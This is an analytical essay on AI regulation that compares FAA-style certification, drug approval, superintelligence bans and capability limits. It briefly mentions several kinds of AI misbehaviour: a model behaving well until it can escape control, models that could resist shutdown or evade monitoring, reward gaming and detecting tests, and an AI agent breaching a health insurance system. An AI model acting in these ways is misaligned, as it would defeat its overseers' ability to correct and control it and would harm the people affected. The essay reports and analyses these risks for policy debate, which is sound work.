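Companies have to pay for approval before their product earns any money. Lyons argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford this much more easily than a start-up, and that economists were therefore less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. He adds that companies would have to make their products more alike to qualify. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the same argument about cost for university labs and developers of open models, which lack lawyers and compliance teams. Amodei's proposal in June also raised suspicion that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its position, as Axios had predicted it would in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

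Supporters of regulation reply that the bills exempt small firms. If a review cost $20 million, that would be twice the annual revenue of a start-up that earned $10 million. It would be only 4 percent of revenue for a company at Anthropic's proposed threshold of $500 million, and 0.4 percent for one at the $5 billion threshold for the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessments.

The thresholds answer most of this objection, but companies could still face a shortage of assessors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* accepts that the FRONTIER Act would not send a "garage lab" to a licensing board. It warns, however, that if only a handful of organisations qualify as assessors, companies could wait months for an appointment, which would amount to a ban. The bill would require the GAO to check each year whether there are enough assessors and whether new ones can enter the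 market. Exempt start-ups could also face delays, because many build their products on a large developer's model and would have to wait for that model to be approved.

Exempting small firms also weakens the case for relying on liability. A start-up with $50 million could pay only a small part of the damages from a billion-dollar disaster, so the firms exempt from review would also have the least to lose in court.

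Any rule with a large fixed cost has this effect, whether it requires approval, an audit or a long report. The objection therefore concerns the cost of the rules and whom they cover, and is not a reason to exempt the largest developers.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot switch off these copies and no regulator can find them all, so an order like the one that grounded the 787 would achieve very little.

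Controls on nuclear weapons have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a fundamental weakness of licensing. In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach for longer, a government would have to restrict open models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually the publication of research. Castro adds that a US licence would not bind foreign developers, whose open models Americans could still download.

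Opponents of treating AI as a high-risk industry cite encryption as their main precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and policy changes later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison favours the opponents because encryption mostly protects people, whereas an AI model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and it is not yet clear who gains more.

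Critics of the high-risk model would spend the effort on resilience, making society better at withstanding attacks. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help using AI to find and fix flaws in their software. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully, and governments would track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they have been used mainly for defence.

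Supporters of regulation reply that if nobody can recall a model, it is more important to examine it before the developer publishes the weights. The review would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has urged the Trump administration to standardise how it evaluates open models.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They write that government testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. A delay of a few months may be enough to fix widely used software, but probably not to replace outdated systems in every hospital. Delay also helps much less if nobody uses it to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has so far done little to build resilience.

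The argument that open models escape control is a reason to doubt that approval can be a permanent barrier, but it is a stronger reason not to rely on developers to monitor and report incidents after release. A company that runs its own model can search its logs for incidents, as Anthropic did. Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer has no logs to search and may never learn of an incident.

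### Altman on accepting some harm

In a Politico interview published on 4 October 2026, Sam Altman said "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He was explaining how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he would not trade those benefits for a world without major hacks, scams or other misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. He also thought it dangerous to shut people out of the technology and the power it brings. According to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'*, Altman said that lighter regulation meant accepting some harm while society "figures out the resilience".

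The remark caused an outcry, but much of the coverage left out its limits. Altman would accept "bounded risks", meaning risks that people understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk". OpenAI had also backed California's transparency law in August and asked the state to extend it to cover how models are monitored during development.

Altman is right on the general principle that regulation should accept some harm, as every safety regulator does. The FAA's target allows one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and the public broadly tolerates road rules under which cars kill many people every year. An AI law that tried to prevent every scam would have to restrict many harmless uses.

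The harder question is who consents to the risk. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that nobody had elected Altman to make that decision, Illinois's Democratic governor, J. B. Pritzker, made a similar point, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked which bad things Altman had in mind, from lost jobs to mass extinction, according to Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*. An airline passenger chooses to fly, and a public agency sets the level of risk under laws that voters can change. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither did the Australian patients whose health insurance system an OpenAI agent breached.

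People exposed to AI's risks have not agreed to them, but patients waiting for a discovery that AI might speed up have not agreed to a delay either. This is a reason to have public institutions weigh the risks against the harm of delay, rather than leave the decision solely to a company that profits from faster release.

Altman's distinction also depends on someone finding out whether a model's risks are bounded or catastrophic, which is the purpose of the tests Amodei wants. Altman's argument therefore counts against any rule, before or after release, that aims to eliminate all harm, but not against an approval process limited to catastrophic risks.

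### What the critics would accept

Few of these critics oppose all regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. They say the FAA's 2016 rules for small drones encouraged people to use drones by clarifying what was legal. Castro wants more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models in partnership with their developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has joined Frazier in proposing voluntary testing and argues that the executive branch has no clear legal authority to make it mandatory (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, 2026).

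Some critics of treating AI as a high-risk industry now prefer even a formal system to the present one. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, still considers drug-style approval deeply flawed and open to political abuse, but notes that the drug regulator at least works under a statute, gives reasons and allows appeals. The government published no standard when it restricted Anthropic's models and reportedly asked OpenAI to delay one of its own. Londoño wants Congress to replace this practice with a narrow law.

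In November, Cato described what such a law might contain. The government could shut down a model only if the model met a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, such as the one in Anthropic's draft bill, and only after proving its case to a judge. Emergencies would have a faster procedure. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders. But the government would need test results to prove that a model was dangerous, and if testing were voluntary, the developer of the most dangerous model could refuse to test it.

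## The case that AI needs stricter control than aviation

Altman would accept "bounded risks" from AI but not catastrophic ones. People who want AI controlled more strictly than aviation doubt that a system like the FAA's could prevent catastrophes. Aviation became safe largely by investigating crashes. The worst crashes killed hundreds of people, and after each one investigators could look for the cause and warn other airlines. If an AI system killed everyone, or permanently escaped human control, nobody could apply the lesson.

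This argument is strongest for extinction and permanent loss of control. An engineered disease that killed ten million people would be terrible, but governments could still change the rules afterward. People can also learn from near misses before a disaster, as they did from the Hugging Face break-in. But a model that could escape human control might also be able to behave well until it had the chance, so a near miss might not come first.

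Amodei partly agrees. In the essay that proposed an FAA for AI, he wrote that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, and may then need stricter rules than the ones he was proposing. He thinks severe biological risks, for example, may be much harder to manage than cyberattacks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the worst outcome could be far deadlier. He still advised against writing the stricter rules yet, since it is hard to design good rules for dangers that have not appeared. Waiting worked tolerably well for cyberattacks, because Mythos revealed the danger before anyone had caused a disaster with it, but if a harm is irreversible, the first clear evidence of the danger could be the harm itself.

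### Estimates from inside the companies

Amodei has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to the Common Dreams article on AI share offerings. The article also cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus, in which the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that could resist shutdown. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

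These are personal judgements that are not based on a record of past failures. Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction. Scholz and Cerón Uribe were speaking in support of a ban, so they do not represent AI company staff as a whole. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, it would be very unusual for the head of an aircraft manufacturer to put the chance of disaster for the whole industry at one in four.

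Amodei also thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risk "very small". In the newsletter post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

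### The aviation target applied to extinction

The FAA tolerates a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. For an airliner carrying 300 people, the expected number of deaths is:

10⁻⁹ × 300 = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

To keep the same figure for an event that would kill all eight billion people on Earth, its probability would have to be no more than:

(3 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per hour

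This is about once in three trillion years, or more than 200 times the age of the universe.

The comparison is rough. The FAA does not count expected deaths, and its target is the same for an airliner with 100 seats as for one with 500. The target also applies separately to each type of failure on each aircraft. If each aircraft had 100 such types of failure, as British regulators assumed for Concorde, and 10,000 airliners were in the air at once, the target would allow aviation as a whole a million times as many expected deaths per hour. The matching limit for extinction would then be about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, or once in three million years. But counting deaths treats extinction as equal to about 27 million crashes, and many people would consider it much worse because there would be no later generations.

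No evidence could show that an AI system met even the looser limit. Nobody can observe such a rate directly, because doing so would take three million years, longer than humans have existed. Running a million copies of a model would accumulate hours faster, but the copies would all share the same flaws. Engineers also could not calculate the rate from individual parts, as they do for aircraft, because nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model.

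A calculation could also be wrong. Suppose that engineers arrived at a rate below the looser limit, but there was a 1 percent chance that they had overlooked something and the true rate was once in a million hours. That possibility alone would contribute:

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is more than 250 times the looser limit, no matter how good the rest of the analysis is. Boeing made such a mistake in its estimate for the 787's batteries.

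Some people conclude that if no test could show that a system is safe enough, governments should restrict the activity itself. The arithmetic does not show that AI could cause extinction, and it would set an equally demanding standard for any other technology that might. But it means that a certificate could not rule out the danger, so the argument for a ban depends on whether the danger is real.

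### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on the 23rd. It would permanently ban anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill they introduced uses a narrower definition, covering AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The change matters because current models already match people at many tasks.

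The bill would also pause work on less capable systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, which is also the EU's threshold. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The head of the department could change the criteria for advanced AI.

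A separate ban covers six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six, even for a company's internal use. Aviation has no rule like this, since manufacturers can fly prototypes before certification.

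Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* adds that employees could be barred from the industry for ten years.

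Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that these rules would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, and both abilities are on the list. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden capability. Removing the ability to automate AI research would be very difficult, since a model that writes excellent software is useful for building other models. Deception is an even broader category, because any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie.

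Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. The current bill uses the term once without defining it, so a narrower bill would need to specify how much AI may help develop better AI.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what people want, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise over time, but a company could pass each threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, these would focus on whether people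 can still monitor what the model is doing.

OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of *p* each time, its perplexity is 1 ÷ *p*, so a probability of one in four gives a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

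Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. It does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and improves by being scored on the results.

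IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news story, reports figures from Kaplan's article that show how much this matters. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where higher scores mean greater capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
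| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure. If they could not improve pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning. A badly designed training task can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developer intended. In Anthropic's tests, models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, although they may have been better at detecting tests.

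Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants outside auditors based inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to build its successor. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They would exempt some safety and product work but count doubtful cases as capability work, because companies would otherwise relabel their research to escape the limit.

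OpenAI's proposal is weaker on enforcement than on measurement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, because the figures come from its internal code. In an essay published the same day, Amodei instead called for a law that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block training as well as release. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. These proposals go beyond Anthropic's June framework, which concentrated on release.

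### Speculation, enforcement and delay

The most common objection is that extinction from AI is speculative. The sponsors of the ban reply by citing the break-ins by AI models in 2026. These show that developers can lose control of a model temporarily, but not that they could lose it permanently. The evidence on recursive self-improvement is more direct. According to Reason, the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

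Supporters also argue that even a small probability of catastrophe is enough to justify stricter control. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. But this reasoning could justify banning almost anything that someone can imagine ending the world, so supporters need evidence that the probability is not vanishingly small. The incidents and METR's findings are reason to take the risk seriously, but they cannot show whether the probability is 25 percent or a tiny fraction of that.

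A ban is harder to enforce than a certification requirement. An airline gains nothing from an aircraft it can't fly, but a company could secretly use a banned model for research. Prison sentences would give employees a strong reason to refuse to take part or to report the violation. The United States could not enforce the ban on foreign developers, and opponents expect China to take the lead if the United States stops. Sanders answers that the two countries would have to negotiate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. The bill would make it US policy to seek such an agreement but would not delay the ban until one was reached.

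ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If US companies released models six months later, their Chinese rivals would also wait longer to learn from them. This is a good argument for modest delays and limits on computing power, but a weaker one for the Sanders and Casar pause, which has no fixed end and could outlast a lead of 14 months.

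Voluntary restraint is difficult too. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, although this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether its rivals were following similar standards. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. A long pause would leave it paying for computers it could not fully use.

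Delay would also cost lives if AI brings new treatments. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would hold back medicine, science and productivity. Supporters reply that people can still enjoy a delayed benefit, whereas extinction would end all of them. That is no comfort to patients who would die during the delay. Suppose that a pause put back by two years treatments that would save a million lives a year. It would cost two million lives, and on expected deaths alone it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than:

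2 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000

Someone who accepts an estimate anywhere near Amodei's would readily make this trade if the pause made AI safer. If developers elsewhere carried on, or if companies spent the two years waiting instead of improving their safeguards, the delay would still harm the patients and might not lower the risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to confront superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

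## Whether heavy safety regulation lets an industry grow

People who want a pause accept that it would hold AI back. Those who want an AI regulator modeled on the FAA hope to avoid this, since air travel grew enormously under strict safety rules. Teo claims that air travel would never have grown without those rules, but this is a causal claim and needs more evidence than the fact that the rules and the growth coincided.

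The answer also depends on which industry is used as the example. Aviation is the favourite example partly because it did so well. Light aircraft, supersonic airliners and American nuclear power also had strict rules, and all three shrank or stalled.

### Safer flights and more passengers

Early airline travel was dangerous. TIME reported from government figures for the second half of 1929 that someone who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled US airliners might die in a crash in the 106th year, or roughly one death per million miles. For the first half of 1930, TIME's *AERONAUTICS* put it at the 282nd year, or roughly one death per 2.8 million miles, though there were so few flights that a few crashes could change the figure a lot. In 1939, according to TIME, nine passengers died in about 733 million passenger miles, or one per 81 million. That was an unusually good year, and 1936 and 1937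 had been far worse than 1933.

In 1946 US airlines carried 14 million passengers and 79 died, TIME's *TRANSPORT* reported, which is about one in 177,000. For later decades, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk worldwide, including deaths from deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study* gives their results:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
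| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Airline traffic grew at the same time, from about 310 million passengers worldwide in 1970 to 3.7 billion in 2016. At the 1968–1977 level of risk, more than 10,000 of the 2016 passengers would have died, or about 29 a day. At the 2008–2017 level, about 470 would have died that year.

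IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, with eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board. That was one fatal accident per 4.8 million flights, slightly worse than the average of one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025. A decade earlier the five-year average was one per 3.5 million.

In these figures, safety improved as traffic grew, but this could have happened for several reasons. Safer flights may have attracted passengers. A growing industry could also afford newer aircraft and better training, and better engines could have made flying both safer and cheaper.

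Some evidence suggests that fear keeps people from flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because people drove instead of flying. Twenty-nine deaths a day in air crashes would probably also discourage people from flying. But Americans still drive, even though about 41,000 people died on American roads in 2023. Perhaps people demand more safety when someone else is in control.

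The best evidence that rules and institutions affect safety comes from comparing countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022 the risk of death per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the worst group as in the best, although airlines everywhere buy most of their large jets from the same two manufacturers. Poorer countries also have older aircraft and worse airports, so weak oversight cannot explain the whole gap. IATA reports that airlines on the register of its safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit, so the difference does not show how much the audit itself helps.

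### Why airlines wanted the 1926 Act

In the early 1920s the United States was one of the few countries without a national policy on civil aviation. Anyone could build an aircraft and sell rides in it. Downs writes in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* that the new airlines faced a sceptical public, had inadequate aircraft, and lacked liability insurance, airports and marked routes. According to the FAA's own history, industry leaders urged Congress to act because they believed aviation could not otherwise reach its full commercial potential.

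Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". In *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, Lee (1984) calls this hyperbole, because Hoover knew of other industries that wanted regulation, but agrees that aviation's supporters wanted it.

The Air Commerce Act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The first regulations followed on 31 December 1926. The department phased them in, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. Owners, pilots and mechanics who applied by 1 May 1927 could keep working until July while officials processed their applications, and those who did not apply risked a $500 fine. The first type certificate went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane.

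Passenger numbers on US airlines grew before flying had a good safety record, which weakens the case that trust in the new rules created the market. The airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and more than 170,000 in 1929, the worst year on record for fatal accidents. Ouyang reports in *Stratospheric safety standards* that there were 51 that year, a rate that would mean about 7,000 accidents a year with today's traffic. Passengers may have trusted the licences despite the accidents.

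Other events also drew people and money into aviation. Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927 made flying fashionable. A 1925 law let the Post Office pay private companies to carry mail, which gave them an income before they had many passengers. Downs thinks this law made federal regulation inevitable because it brought big business into aviation.

The 1926 Act also made the government responsible for navigation aids. A board that President Coolidge appointed in 1925 had said that the United States lagged behind Europe in passenger traffic because it lacked infrastructure. By January 1929 the Commerce Department had completed a chain of light beacons across the continent, and by June seven radio beacons marked routes including New York to Omaha. The department that wrote the safety rules was therefore making night flying practical as well.

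The Act is good evidence that an industry can want safety rules and grow quickly under them. It is weaker evidence for Teo's claim, because nobody can separate the effect of the licences from the effects of the beacons and mail contracts.

### Jets, radar and cheaper tickets

After the Second World War, new technology accounted for much of the improvement in airline safety. Jet engines have fewer moving parts than large piston engines, and jets fly above most bad weather. The fatal accident rate also fell with each generation of jets, from 3 per million flights for the earliest to 0.1 for the latest.

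The FAA made airlines adopt some of this technology, though it did not invent it. After TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the agency required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The device already existed, and some airlines would have bought it anyway, but because of the rule every airline had it within about a year. Similarly, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress paid for a larger radar network and created the agency that became the FAA.

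Cheaper tickets explain much of the later growth. Until 1978 a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled airlines' routes and fares and kept most new competitors out. Congress then removed these controls. The GAO calculated in 2006 that the median fare had fallen almost 40 percent since 1980, after adjusting for inflation. Fares had also been falling before 1978 as jets replaced propeller aircraft, so deregulation was not responsible for the whole decline.

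Congress left the FAA's safety rules in place when it deregulated fares. The risk of death kept falling afterward, although critics had feared that airlines in a price war would neglect maintenance. This suggests that limits on fares and on new competitors had restrained airlines more than the safety rules had. For AI, this is a reason to keep safety reviews separate from rules about who may enter the market.

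### Where aviation did not grow

The strict rules for airliners are expensive to meet. The economist Eli Dourado writes in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting* that developing and certifying an airliner can cost billions of dollars. Only Boeing and Airbus now sell large airliners worldwide. Lockheed stopped making them in the 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997.

Certification is only part of the reason smaller airliner manufacturers are at a disadvantage. Suppose an airliner costs $15 billion to develop. A company that sells 1,000 has to recover $15 million on each, and one that sells 200 has to recover $75 million. If certification accounts for a tenth of the cost, abolishing it would reduce these amounts to $13.5 million and $67.5 million, and the smaller company would still have to recover five times as much per aircraft. Bombardier of Canada got its C Series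 airliner certified but ran short of money, and gave Airbus control of the programme in 2018.

Critics of certification most often cite light aircraft. US manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Dourado blames the decline on about 70 years of mistaken policy, and notes that the government tightened certification in 1945 and 1965. He also mentions that cheap surplus military aircraft flooded the market after World War II.

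Certification does not fit the timing very well as the main cause of the decline, because deliveries peaked in 1978, 13 years after the 1965 change. High fuel prices, a recession and a large stock of used aircraft all reduced demand after that. Manufacturers also complained about lawsuits. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in 1986, citing the cost of liability, and resumed a decade later, after Congress barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. Liability may have hurt this industry more than certification did, although critics of regulatory approval often recommend liability as the lighter alternative.

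Dourado does not want to abolish the strict rules for airliners. He praises the FAA's "safety continuum", under which rules are lighter when fewer people are at risk. Companies that carry paying passengers in large jets face the strictest rules, while amateurs can build and fly experimental aircraft without a type certificate. Engineers used composite materials in experimental aircraft for decades before Boeing built most of the 787 from them.

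Rules that are too strict can also push people towards more dangerous options. Dourado cites FAA data in which amateur-built aircraft had about twice the fatal accident rate of light-sport aircraft, which are small factory-built planes that follow industry standards and need no type certificate. The FAA proposed expanding the light-sport category to include larger and faster aircraft, partly so that pilots would choose them over amateur-built ones. It issued the final rule in July 2025.

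Supersonic travel is different because the main restriction concerns noise. Since 1973 the FAA has banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, which kept Concorde off routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's own supersonic airliner in 1971, and Concorde used so much fuel that it might have struggled even without the ban. In June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set noise limits instead. The ban used speed as a proxy for noise, so a company had nothing to gain by designing a quieter supersonic aircraft. A compute threshold for AI could have the same fault if developers faced the same restrictions however safe their models were.

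### Drugs

A new drug goes through three phases of human trials before approval. The Food and Drug Administration gives typical sizes and success rates for each:

| Phase | People | Main purpose | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Safety and dosage | About 70 percent |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it works, and side effects | About 33 percent |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works, and rarer side effects | 25 to 30 percent |

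Multiplying the three shares gives an overall success rate of 6 or 7 percent. Most drugs that fail do so because they don't work well enough or are unsafe, which a company would want to know even without a regulator. After the trials, the agency aims to review a new drug within ten months, or six for a priority drug.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. This exaggerates the regulator's share of the delay, since the 10 to 15 years include the research and the trials. But the regulator decides which trials a company has to run, so it causes more delay than the ten months it spends on review.

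Two disasters shaped American drug law. The Massengill poisonings led to the 1938 requirement that companies show their drugs are safe. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, repeatedly asked for more evidence. By the time the company withdrew the application in 1962, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with them. The 17 known cases in the United States occurred because the company had given the drug to doctors for testing. If Americans had used thalidomide at the West German rate, the United States would probably have had more than 10,000 cases.

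Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the 1938 law. The 1962 amendments went further and required companies to prove through controlled trials that a drug works. They also gave the agency more control over the trials and ended the rule that let a company sell a drug if the agency had not objected in time.

The economist Sam Peltzman measured the effect of the 1962 drug amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before 1962, but only about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market to estimate that, without the amendments, they would still have introduced about 40 a year. He also looked for a benefit. If the old system had let through many useless drugs, doctors should have stopped prescribing them once they learned from experience, but he found little sign of this.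 He concluded that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs would.

Critics questioned both halves of the calculation. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide made companies more cautious in every country. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. In the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the American rules roughly halved it again. This supports Peltzman's view that the amendments reduced innovation, but the estimated effect is smaller than in a simple before-and-after comparison.

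Peltzman's critics have stronger evidence on the benefits. The government reviewed the drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had reached decisions on most of about 3,400 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of these, so their prescribing was not a reliable sign that a drug worked.

The decline in research productivity also lasted too long for one law to explain it. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. The causes they named included cautious regulators and the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs. The industry kept growing, and the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, more than in a typical year before 1962.

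Estimates of deaths from delayed drug approvals are uncertain because nobody can observe which patients would have lived. The best-known case is beta blockers, which treat heart disease. The United States approved the first one, propranolol, three years after Europe, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that such delays caused thousands of deaths a year. But British patients also got practolol, a beta blocker that damaged some people's eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the 1970s. Estimates that count only the deaths from delay leave out the harm avoided by keeping drugs like practolol off the market.

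In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to measure the benefits and harms of faster drug review. They studied a 1992 law that let the agency charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took away at most 56,000. By these estimates, faster review was worthwhile even if the harm was at the top of its range.

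The deadlines also caused problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need a serious safety warning or be withdrawn later. The NSA could face the same deadline pressure under the American AI Security Act.

None of the main AI bills would make a developer prove that its model is useful, only that it is not too dangerous. That makes them closer to the 1938 drug law, under which companies introduced new drugs at a high rate, than to the 1962 amendments that Peltzman studied.

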